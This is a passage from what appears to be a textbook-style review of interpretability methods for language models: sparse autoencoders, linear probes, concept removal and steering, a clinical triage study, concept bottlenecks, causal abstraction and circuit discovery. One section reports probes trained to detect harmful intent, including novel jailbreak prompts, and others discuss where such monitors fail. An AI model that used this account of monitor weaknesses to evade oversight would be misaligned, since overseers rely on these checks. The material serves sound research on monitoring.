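The features have no labels at first. In a research update from March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe the usual way of labelling them. Researchers give a language model texts that activate a feature strongly, moderately and not at all, and the model writes a description of what activates it. To check the description, they ask a model to predict how active the feature will be on other texts, and compare the predictions with the real values. The label therefore describes which texts activate the feature, not how the feature affects the output.

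The sparsity term can also keep a feature from activating when its concept is present. In the earlier example with three arrows, danger was (1, 0) and medication was (−0.5, 0.87), so a message with both has the activation (0.5, 0.87). An SAE with those two features can rebuild this exactly, with a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If it also has a feature for "dangerous medication" that points along (0.5, 0.87), it can rebuild the activation with a penalty of only λ. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the danger feature doesn't activate on messages about dangerous medication. Researchers call this absorption. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature for words starting with S that doesn't activate on "short" because a feature specific to "short" activates instead. A nurse who relied on the danger feature could therefore miss overdoses.

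A single feature may also split in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for "bank" may divide into one for investment banks and another for river banks. This can be an improvement, but it means the number of features for danger depends partly on the dictionary size a researcher chose.

The features can change even when the model and the data stay the same. Barez and colleagues report that if researchers train the same SAE twice from different random starting values, often fewer than half of the features match. Common and clear-cut features tend to reappear, while rare ones vary a lot. Paracetamol overdoses are presumably rare in general text, so one training run might produce a feature for them and another might not.

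Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features were known. They built the activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some far more common than others. Four SAE designs each accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features. The fourth recovered 43%, nearly all of them among the most common.

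Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so the researchers compared normal SAEs with restricted ones. They restricted the SAEs by fixing the feature directions or the encoder's weights at random values, or by keeping the directions close to random ones. On how well labels predicted their features' activity, the restricted SAEs scored 0.87 and the normal ones 0.90. When a few features had to identify a known concept, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. These results show that the usual scores are too easy to achieve. They don't show that normal SAEs learn nothing, because the mildest restriction still left considerable room for training, with each direction able to turn by up to 37 degrees from its random start.

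### Simple probes against sparse autoencoders

Smith and colleagues tested SAEs on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. They expected a classifier built on a few SAE features to work better on new kinds of prompt than a linear probe on the whole activation, because it would have fewer coincidental patterns to learn. The test prompts came from different datasets than the training prompts. They included new jailbreaks (wordings designed to get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous question.

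The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on these prompts. Single SAE features did much worse and could not fit the training data. Combinations of about 20 features fitted it well, but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on the new prompts. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations had an AUROC on the new prompts 0.04 to 0.05 lower than one trained on the original activations. The team then gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

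The SAEs did help expose a flaw in the data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts turned out to respond to question marks. It worked because only the harmless prompts in the original datasets were questions. The researchers corrected this before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too.

The researcher Sam Marks objected that the comparison was not a fair test of SAEs. Even if an SAE divided activations perfectly into meaningful concepts, a classifier that used only a few of them might not generalise better than an ordinary probe. This is a good reply to the results for small sets of features, but it doesn't explain why probes did worse on activations rebuilt by the SAE. A perfect SAE would rebuild the activations exactly, so a probe would do just as well on them as on the originals.

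Other comparisons mostly agree with DeepMind's. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025) found that SAEs did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods brought no consistent gain. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features and measured F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Linear probes scored 0.974 and the best SAE about 0.88. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in estimating direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the researchers' checks for the same property.

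*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) withheld certain combinations of concepts from training and found that both linear probes and SAEs can fail on them. The three arrows show how this can happen, since the reading for danger got weaker as other concepts were added. A danger probe trained on messages with one concept each could miss the danger in a message about a child who has swallowed tablets.

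If an overseer can name the concept and doctors can label examples, a linear probe is currently a better tool than an SAE. An SAE is more useful for suggesting concepts nobody thought to look for, which a researcher can then check with a probe.

### When the model's feature is not quite the human concept

A probe learns from labels that people provide, but the model's concepts may differ from theirs. In the same online discussion as Marks, another reader imagined a model with a feature for "schmarmful intent", which has a correlation of 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmarks define it. The feature would seem nearly perfect in tests but fail wherever the two concepts differ. Sharkey and colleagues mention real image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the people holding them. A probe for "fish" might do very well on such photographs by detecting fingers.

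Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, propose a way to detect that a list of human concepts is missing something relevant to the outcome. Suppose the nurse thinks in terms of "feels ill" and "can safely wait", which normally oppose each other. Now suppose the model has a feature for early paracetamol poisoning. Patients at that stage often feel fairly well but cannot safely wait, so the feature opposes both of the nurse's concepts. This makes no sense if the two concepts are simply opposites, and Parisini and colleagues call the contradiction frustration. If s(A, B) is the similarity between the directions for A and B, then two human concepts A and B and a model feature F are frustrated when

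sign of s(A, B) ≠ sign of s(A, F) × s(B, F)

In the example, s(A, B) is negative. The other two similarities are also negative, so their product is positive and the signs differ.

An ordinary dot product is a poor measure of similarity because activations contain many features unrelated to the outcome. Parisini and colleagues instead give more weight to directions that strongly affect a prediction of the outcome in borderline cases. They ran 50 simulations with a hidden concept that distorted the known concepts and 50 without such a concept. The weighted measure distinguished the two sets (p = 0.005), but the unweighted one did not (p = 0.12).

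The method takes the model's features from an SAE, so it may miss rare ones. It also can't name the missing concept. Somebody with medical knowledge would have to read the messages that activate the feature and recognise the early stage of poisoning.

### What an overseer may say

Suppose a linear probe at one layer of the clinic's model separates dangerous from harmless messages on several hundred held-out examples. It does far better than the same kind of probe trained on random labels, and it still works on messages where guessing from the district would give the wrong answer. The overseer may then say that, for messages of this kind, the activations at that layer contain easily readable information that closely tracks the doctors' judgement of danger.

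A failed probe doesn't show that the model lacks the concept, since the model might encode it at another layer or in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

The probe's reading of a single message is also less certain than its overall accuracy suggests. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 messages are dangerous, and the probe flags 95% of those and 5% of the harmless ones. It then flags 19 dangerous messages and 49 harmless ones, so only 28% of its flags are correct. A flag is therefore a good reason for the nurse to read the message, but a poor basis for saying that the model recognised danger in it. Even a correct flag doesn't show that the model marked the message because of the danger.

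## When an encoded concept is used in the decision

A model uses an encoded concept if altering that concept inside the model changes the output. It is difficult to alter the concept without changing anything else.

### Three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that activations represent a property:

- **Information:** a probe can predict the property from the activations.
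- **Use:** the model does its task worse if someone removes this information and leaves the rest unchanged.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property, and correcting them improves the output.

Both triage models compared earlier met the first condition for the concept of danger, but the postcode model failed the second, because removing that concept would not have changed its marks.

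The third condition helps locate the error that led a model to mark the student's message "routine". If the activations indicate no danger, and the mark changes to "urgent" when a researcher corrects them, the mark was wrong because the model misrepresented the danger. If the activations already indicate danger, the fault lies in what the later layers did with that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the reverse test, in which putting the danger information from one message into the activations for a harmless one should make the model more likely to treat the harmless message as dangerous.

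*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the third condition redundant for beliefs, since testing for use already involves switching what the activations indicate and watching the result. *Representation in large language models* (2025) also drops the condition, and objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about a model less general. This loss of generality is a drawback for a theory of what models represent, but it matters less to the nurse, who wants to know about one task.

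Requiring the change to leave the model's other information intact helps prevent false positives. In Harding's example, the language model BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children [MASK] at us" and prefers "waves" to "wave". A researcher removes the information about singular and plural, and the preference disappears. But the same change may have disrupted the information about which noun goes with the verb, and that alone could explain the result. Harding therefore requires probes for other properties to give nearly the same predictions before and after the change. Researchers can only check the properties they think of, since nobody can list them all.

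### Removing a concept

The simplest way to remove a concept is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along the concept's direction:

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. After the subtraction, the activation's dot product with v is zero. In the example with three arrows, a message with danger and medication had the activation (0.5, 0.87). Removing the danger direction, (1, 0), leaves (0, 0.87). The reading for danger falls from 0.5 to 0, as intended, but the reading for medication rises from 0.5 to 0.75. If the mark changed, either of these changes could be the cause.

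One subtraction may not remove a concept, because a second probe can often find it along another direction. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe on BERT's final activations, removed the directions it relied on, and repeated both steps on what was left until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how accurately BERT could still predict words, compared with 94% before the removal.

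| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
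| Starts of phrases | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations did great damage, but it took out 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much (last column). The result for parts of speech is much stronger evidence that BERT uses the information. A probe could identify the starts of phrases well (guessing would have been 59% accurate), but removing that information did no harm. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removal did.

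Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may still use information about where phrases start, but in earlier layers. When they hid the word that BERT had to predict, as in its training, removing this information lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 points for removing random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that whether BERT uses the information depends on the task as well as the layer.

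Repeated removal also destroys a lot of unrelated information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) favours two more targeted methods. Mean projection removes the difference-in-means direction, and LEACE provably removes everything that a linear probe could use to identify the concept. Neither removes information about the concept that only a more complex probe could read.

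### Adding a concept

Researchers can also add the direction, which they call steering:

h′ = h + αv

A concept's vector can be added to a model's activations after being multiplied by a number α, which sets the strength. When Sofroniew and colleagues added the vectors for "blissful" and "hostile", the model's preferences shifted.

The best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for steering. In the earlier probe example, the probe's weights were (2, −2), where the −2 cancelled the effect of length. Adding these weights to the activation of a short, harmless message, (0, 1), gives (2, −1), which looks like the activation of a message shorter than any real one. Adding the difference in means, (2, 0), instead gives (2, 1), the activation of a short, dangerous message.

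Steering is also sensitive to the layer, the strength and the prompts, and a direction may activate correlated features that nobody intended, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns. A researcher should therefore compare it with random directions of the same length. Even with that control, removal and steering support different conclusions:

| Test | If the output changes | If it does not change |
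|---|---|---|
| Removing the concept | The output depended on something the removal destroyed, perhaps another concept | The model did not use the concept there, or a copy or another ground took its place |
| Adding the concept | The model can respond to this direction, though it may not have relied on it in the original run | The model ignores the concept, or the push was too weak, in the wrong direction or at the wrong layer |

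The earlier model had such a second ground, since it accepted either danger or a northern postcode. In a transformer, an attention head may also have copied the information about danger to another position before the removal.

### A test on clinical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied a problem very close to the nurse's. They assembled 400 short patient cases, half written by a physician and half taken from real messages and notes about patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged every case and found a hazard in 144. Models wrote a free-text assessment of each case, and a program counted a hazard as detected if the text contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "same day".

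Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards and raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 harmless cases. Yet a linear probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model knows and what it does, but they get that figure by subtracting the share of hazards detected (45.1%) from the AUROC (98.2%), and the two measure different things. Accuracy is a fairer comparison, with the probe correct on 96% of the cases and the model's own answers correct on 70%.

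Part of the remaining gap comes from the scoring program, which did not recognise advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined program reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39. The probe's score may also be inflated. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages, so a probe that detected only where a case came from would have been right 80% of the time. The AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, where activations reflect little more than the words themselves, so the probe probably relied partly on wording rather than on a danger the model had inferred.

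Basu and colleagues then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards by changing activations. They used a second model, Steerling-8B, for the first. It computes scores for 33,732 named concepts on the way to its output, and the researchers overrode the 20 most closely associated with each type of hazard. For the second, they trained an SAE on Qwen and fixed 20 hazard-related features at the levels typical of detected hazards. For the other two, they averaged Qwen's activations over the detected hazards, subtracted the average over the missed ones, and added the resulting direction at layer 22 or 23. (They call the version at layer 22 activation patching, a name that usually means copying activations from another run.)

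| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random version: corrected, lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Qwen: SAE features fixed | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
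| Qwen: direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The Steerling figures cover only the cases the physician wrote. Setting Steerling's hazard concepts to high values typical of detected hazards, instead of zero, made little difference (19 corrected, 24 lost).

The best result, in the last row, still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. The researchers ran out of computing time to test a random direction at strength 10. The effect there is probably real, because at strength 5 their direction had a net gain of 10 cases while a random one had a net loss of 6. But these counts leave out the harmless cases, and a push that makes the model quicker to recommend urgent care could correct missed hazards while also raising more false alarms.

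### Unused danger or weak interventions?

One reading of these results is that Qwen encoded the danger but did not use it, and the probe's accuracy gives this some support. The probe misclassified only 15 of the 400 cases, so it must have been right about at least 64 of the 79 missed hazards. In most cases where Qwen's answer did not count as a detection, then, the probe could read something that tracks danger from its activations.

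But none of the three methods applied to Qwen included the direct test of use, which is to remove the encoded danger concept and check whether the model then misses hazards it had previously detected. Only Steerling was tested this way, and setting random concepts to zero made it miss slightly more of those hazards than setting the hazard concepts to zero. The Qwen experiments tested whether certain pushes could correct mistakes, and there are good reasons to think the pushes were poor.

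The SAE was trained on only 62,662 activations, all from the same 400 cases. About 1,455 of its features were active at a time, compared with 80 to 320 in the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. This is possible, but changing random features had no effect either, so there is no evidence that this method could have changed any answer.

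The direction added at layers 22 and 23 separated hazards that the model reported from hazards that it did not. It was at 60 degrees to the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases, so it was not a direction for danger itself. The number of corrections rose from 5 to 19 as the strength rose from 1 to 10, so adding the direction more strongly, or at several layers, might have produced more corrections.

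The study is therefore better evidence that the interventions were weak than that the model encodes danger without using it in its decisions. It does show that a very accurate probe may not provide an accurate way to correct the model. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate monitor that flags cases for human review, which requires no steering.

### Other gaps between encoding and output

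*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in a task with no medical judgement. The prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and the model must give the first key's value. With 256 tokens of filler, a small Qwen model often gave the wrong value. On those trials, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with 0.739 accuracy, compared with about 0.02 for guessing among all possible values.

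The gap between the information available to a model and the information it uses can be expressed with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The available information is the mutual information between the activations and the correct value, and the used information is the mutual information between the model's answer and the correct value. If a probe's predictions have higher mutual information with the correct value than the model's answers do, the model has provably left some available information unused.

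The comparison with 0.02 may overstate the evidence that the model encoded the right value. The researchers trained the probe only on errors, where the right value is often the one in the prompt that the model is not about to give. A probe could learn to pick out that value even if the activations did not encode which key it belonged to. With 1,024 tokens of filler, repeating the correct assignment near the question raised the score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This repair is useful, but it changes the prompt, so it doesn't show what the model did with the value it had encoded before.

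In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) used steering to test when in training a readable concept begins to affect the output. Xun tested six sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose developers released copies saved during training. Probes could read the target property almost perfectly after step 1,000 of 143,000. Xun added the probe's direction to the model's activations and measured the change in the correct answer's score. In 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect was no larger than random directions would produce. In four of the other five, steering towards the correct answer made it less likely.

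Xun answers the objection that the push was too weak by noting that stronger pushes had no more effect. The direction may still have been wrong, because Xun steered with the probe's own weights, which may be better for detecting the property than for changing it. In the two largest models, the measurement noise was also larger than the biggest effect in the study. The results are a good reason not to assume that a probe's direction can control a model, but they are much weaker evidence that the models ignored the property.

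Ding and Zhang (2026) show in *Causal Tongue-Tie* how much the results of removal and steering can differ. They asked eight models yes/no questions about cause and effect, with prompts that contradicted common sense, for example by stating that smoking prevents lung cancer. Probes recovered the answer the prompt supported at least 96.9% of the time, while the models answered correctly 35% to 53% of the time.

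In Qwen 2.5 7B, the researchers removed the direction for the answer and measured how much the model's predictions still differed between the two questions in each of 30 pairs with opposite answers. The difference shrank by 96%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect, so the model used the direction to tell the questions apart. But steering, which changes the activation's strength along that direction, shifted accuracy by no more than 2.5 points. Someone who ran only the steering test might have concluded that the model ignored the direction. Replacing the whole activation with one from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the errors, but the layer was so late that this may mostly have carried over the other question's answer.

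The wording of the question mattered more than any of these pushes. The same model was right 26% of the time when asked whether one thing caused another, and 99% of the time when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. It could evidently use the information for one form of answer but not the other, which supports Harding's decision to define use relative to a task. Ding and Zhang caution that their original probe partly confounds the answer with the format of the question, and that probes transfer poorly between wordings.

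### Forcing a decision through named concepts

Instead of testing for use afterwards, developers can try to build it in. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. A concept encoder g turns the input x into scores for named concepts, and a label predictor f computes the decision from those scores:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The model is trained both to make correct decisions and to produce concept scores that match human labels. In the clinic, the scores might be for "overdose", "chest pain" and "can safely wait". A nurse who disagrees with a score can change it, and the predictor recalculates the mark. If each score carries information only about its own concept, the list of scores contains everything the predictor could have used.

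Scores often carry more than that, a problem that researchers call leakage. Suppose the danger score is 0.94 for dangerous messages from the north and 0.90 for equally dangerous ones from the south, and the predictor computes

lead = 100 × (danger score − 0.92)

The northern messages get a lead of +2 and the southern ones get −2. The nurse sees a high danger score in both cases and cannot tell that the postcode caused the difference.

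*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. Task leakage means that a concept's score reveals more about the decision than the true concept would, and inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about another concept. Some designs also give the predictor a second input that bypasses the named concepts. Steerling may have a similar weakness. More than 99.9% of its concept scores were below 0.01, and changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues think the concepts contribute very little to Steerling's output.

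Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth having because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model restricted to an incomplete list makes more mistakes. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes letting the scores carry extra information but training the model to decide correctly whenever people set all the concepts themselves. The leaky danger score above already allows some correction. If the nurse raises a southern message's score to 1, its lead becomes +8 and the mark changes to "urgent".

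This defence is reasonable for someone who wants accurate decisions that people can correct, but it is less help to someone who wants to know the grounds for a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no model with an incomplete list of concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. But if the predictor receives only a yes or no for each concept, they completely determine the mark, however short the list is. An incomplete list then leads to more wrong marks, but the predictor has no hidden grounds for them.

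Even a strict bottleneck explains only the step from concepts to decision. The concept encoder is an ordinary neural network that could score "danger" partly from the postcode and still match the doctors' labels on every audited message. A researcher would have to follow the computation inside the encoder to find out how it arrived at the score.

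## When an explanation describes the computation

A test of use shows that an output depends on a concept. An account of the computation also describes the steps between the concepts and the output, their order, and the rule that combines them.

Suppose the clinic wants its model to mark a message "urgent" if there is a danger sign and nobody has treated it. Let D be 1 when a message reports a danger sign, and T be 1 when it reports a treatment. The model might follow the clinic's rule, or it might mark a message "urgent" whenever D and T differ:

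| Message | D | T | Clinic's rule | "D and T differ" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain, nothing taken | 1 | 0 | urgent | urgent |
| Allergic reaction, paramedics have treated it | 1 | 1 | routine | routine |
| Prescription query | 0 | 0 | routine | routine |
| Thank-you note for an injection | 0 | 1 | routine | urgent |

If the clinic tests only messages of the first three kinds, both rules give the right mark every time. The obvious tests of whether a model uses a concept don't distinguish the rules either. Under both rules, the chest pain message becomes "routine" if a researcher removes the danger sign from the activations or adds a treatment. A model following either rule therefore uses both concepts, but only one rule handles the thank-you note correctly.

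The intermediate steps can matter as much as the rule. A model could match each danger sign with its treatment before choosing the mark, or it could skip the matching and add everything up:

lead = 4D − 4T − 2

This gives the right mark for all four messages in the table. But suppose a patient has had an injection for an allergic reaction and now has untreated chest pain. D and T are both 1, so the lead is −2 and the mark is "routine". The treatment for the allergic reaction has cancelled out the danger sign from the chest pain. A model that first matched each treatment to its danger sign would mark this message "urgent".

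### Marr's three levels

The vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to describe a machine that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. The computational level covers the goal and why it is appropriate. Here, the goal is for a nurse to see urgent messages first. The algorithmic level covers how information is represented and which steps lead from input to output, such as D, T and the rule that combines them. The implementation level covers how the machine physically carries out those steps, which a language model does by multiplying large tables of numbers on computer chips.

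Marr's labels can be confusing, because the steps by which a model combines concepts belong to his algorithmic level, not his computational one. Developers know the implementation in full and usually have a fair idea of the goal, but they lack knowledge of the algorithmic level in between.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal steps. If the clinic's model follows the "D and T differ" rule, the clinic's own rule is behaviourally faithful on the first three kinds of message but not explanatorily faithful.

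### Testing a program against a network

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a network carries out a given program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, set out a version that starts with a program, a network, and a mapping from the program's variables to parts of the network. The program describes the network if changing a part of the network always has the same effect, once translated through the mapping, as changing the matching variable in the program:

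translation of (network's result after the change) = program's result after the matching change

In one of their examples of a mapping, a small network checks whether two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the same, using two neurons that compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both neurons are zero when the inputs are equal, and exactly one is positive when the inputs differ. The mapping assigns the program's variable "these two match" to the pair of neurons, because neither represents it alone, and gives it the value 1 when the neurons are equal. A mapping may also leave some neurons out.

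The usual test is an interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls them the base and the source. For the clinic's rule, the base could be the message about chest pain and the source the one about the treated allergic reaction. The test of T has four steps:

1. Run the network on the source and record the part of the activations that the mapping assigns to T.
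2. Run the network on the base, overwriting the same part with the recorded numbers.
3. Make the same swap in the program. D stays at 1 and T changes from 0 to 1, so the program predicts "routine".
4. Compare the network's mark with the prediction.

If the network's mark changes from "urgent" to "routine", the swap counts as one piece of evidence for the program, as *MIB* (2025) puts it. But a network that followed the "D and T differ" rule would also pass this test. To tell the two rules apart, the researcher needs to use the prescription query as the base. Copying T from the treated allergic reaction then gives D = 0 and T = 1. The clinic's rule predicts "routine" for these values, but the network that follows the "D and T differ" rule marks the message "urgent". None of the clinic's test messages had this combination of values, which the swap created inside the network.

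Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the program's. Three kinds of test message, each serving as base and as source, give nine possible swaps of T. The network that follows the "D and T differ" rule matches the clinic's rule on eight of them, an accuracy of 89%. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that a program abstracts the network exactly if its accuracy is 100% and approximately if it is lower.

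The 89% figure overstates how well the program describes the computation. In five of the nine swaps, the source has the same value of T as the base, so nothing should change. Of the four swaps that do change T, only three match the prediction, or 75%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to test. An accuracy figure therefore means little without a description of the swaps behind it.

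The researcher could now replace the clinic's rule with "D and T differ" and get 100%. Geiger and colleagues discuss why someone might prefer a simpler program that fits slightly less well. It may predict new cases better, and it lets people describe the network's departures from it as errors. In the clinic test, the failed swap is probably the most useful result, because it suggests that the model will mark thank-you notes about injections "urgent", which anybody can check by sending it one.

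In practice, a researcher has to find the mapping. Models often spread a variable over many neurons, so the search usually begins by rotating the activations, that is, describing them with a new set of axes. Distributed alignment search trains the rotation so that swapping values along some of the new axes produces the outputs the program predicts. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. Researchers failed to find the expected program when they assigned its variables to groups of neurons, but they found it after a rotation.

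### The non-linear representation dilemma

Training a mapping until the program's predictions come true is risky, because a mapping with enough freedom might succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. Their theorem concerns mappings that may transform a layer's activations in any reversible way, including ways far more complicated than rotation. With such mappings, any program for a task fits any network that meets five conditions:

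- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the program's variables in the right order.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, a complicated enough mapping can work out D and T itself, because an activation identifies its message and the mapping can in effect recognise that message. After a swap, the mapping can supply an activation that happens to make the network output what the program predicts. Hewitt and Liang's objection to flexible probes has the same basis, and it applies here even though the researcher has intervened on the network.

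The researchers also tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The program's one intermediate variable records the order in which the names appear. The networks were Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible mappings reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on untrained models with random weights. With rotations alone, accuracy came close to 100% only in the fully trained model.

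This is a dilemma because a researcher who allows only linear mappings, such as rotations, may miss a variable that the model encodes in some other way, but allowing any mapping makes it possible to "find" almost any program. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear mappings when there is reason to believe that the model encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, they see no principled way to decide how complicated a mapping may be. Even with linear mappings, the accuracy of the mapping was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that linear mappings can also learn part of the task.

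Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They agree that a network implements all these programs in a minimal sense, because the mapping lets someone control the network as the program predicts. But they deny that every such program is a good explanation. People usually want an explanation that also predicts behaviour they have not yet observed, and a contrived mapping is unlikely to provide one.

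One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. The flexible mapping passed ordinary tests on unseen sentences but failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Exposing the failure therefore required test data that differed from the training data in the right way. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues, who used only linear mappings and found that locating a program's variables inside a model helped predict how the model would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that judges whether a price lies between two numbers might get the price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

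This answer suits an overseer, who mostly cares about the next message. It doesn't settle which mappings to allow, but it suggests some requirements for anyone who claims to have found a program in a model. The mapping should be as simple as possible, it should work on new kinds of message, and the same procedure should fail on a model with random weights. The claim should also specify where the network represents each variable, because somebody who wants to correct the variable T inside the model needs to know that. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a program and a network can agree exactly under interventions without this showing where those variables are represented.

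### Finding the parts that matter

Researchers can use causal abstraction only if they already have a program in mind. When they don't, they often start by looking for a circuit, the parts of the model and the connections between them that produce a behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it and a way of measuring it. They decide whether to treat the model as a collection of attention heads and MLPs, or of smaller units. Then they replace activations, one part at a time, to see which parts are unnecessary for the behaviour.

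Replacing activations with those from another run is called activation patching. It is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but it needs no program to predict the result. If S is the part to replace and M is the measure of behaviour, then

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

Suppose a model marks the message about 20 paracetamol "urgent" with a lead of +2, and an otherwise identical message about 2 paracetamol "routine" with a lead of −2. A researcher copies one head's output from the second run into the first, and the lead drops to +0.5, so the head's effect is 1.5.

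Researchers sometimes replace a part's output with zeros or with its average, rather than with values from another run. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer values from another run, because zeros and averages can put a model into states it would never reach on its own. In their tests, though, the better choice varied between models. On tiny transformers built to carry out known programs, their automated search recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros and did badly with values from other runs. On a model that completes the documentation of computer code, zeros did far worse, giving a circuit with more connections (177 against 98) that reproduced the model's behaviour less well.

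Activation patching takes one run for each part, but it doesn't show where a part's influence goes. Path patching shows this by replacing what one part sends to another. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can change one head's contribution to a later MLP's input and leave the rest of that input alone. But a model has far more connections than parts. Conmy and colleagues counted about 32,000 in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019.

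Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the search. It starts at the output and works backwards, testing each connection by replacing what it carries. If this makes the output probabilities differ from the full model's by only slightly more than before, ACDC deletes the connection and moves on:

delete if (difference without the connection) − (difference with it) < τ

The researcher sets ACDC's threshold τ, and a higher value gives a smaller circuit. One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", for which GPT-2 Small prefers endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and the circuit included all five types of component they had identified.

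ACDC needs a separate run for each connection it tests, and its results can change with the threshold, the replacement values and the order of testing. It also tends to miss parts that work against the model's answer, although an overseer might want to know about them.

Backup grounds cause another kind of omission. Suppose a researcher runs ACDC on the earlier model that accepted either danger or a northern postcode. The message comes from a northern patient in danger, and the replacement values come from a harmless message from the south. If ACDC replaces the danger signal first, the lead stays at +2 because of the postcode, so ACDC deletes the danger connection. When it then replaces the postcode signal as well, the lead falls to −2, so it keeps the postcode connection. If ACDC had tested the connections in the opposite order, it would have kept the danger connection instead. Conmy and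 colleagues confirmed the problem on a toy transformer with two inputs of this kind, where ACDC found only one.

### A faster estimate

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these thousands of runs with an estimate. Their method, edge attribution patching, relies on the gradient, which measures how fast M changes when the value on a connection changes slightly:

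estimated change in M = (replacement value − normal value) × gradient

For a list of numbers, the multiplication is a dot product. The method needs a normal run, a run on the other input, and a backward pass, the calculation that training uses to get all the gradients at once. These three steps are enough to estimate the effect of every connection in the model, and the researcher keeps the connections with the largest effects.

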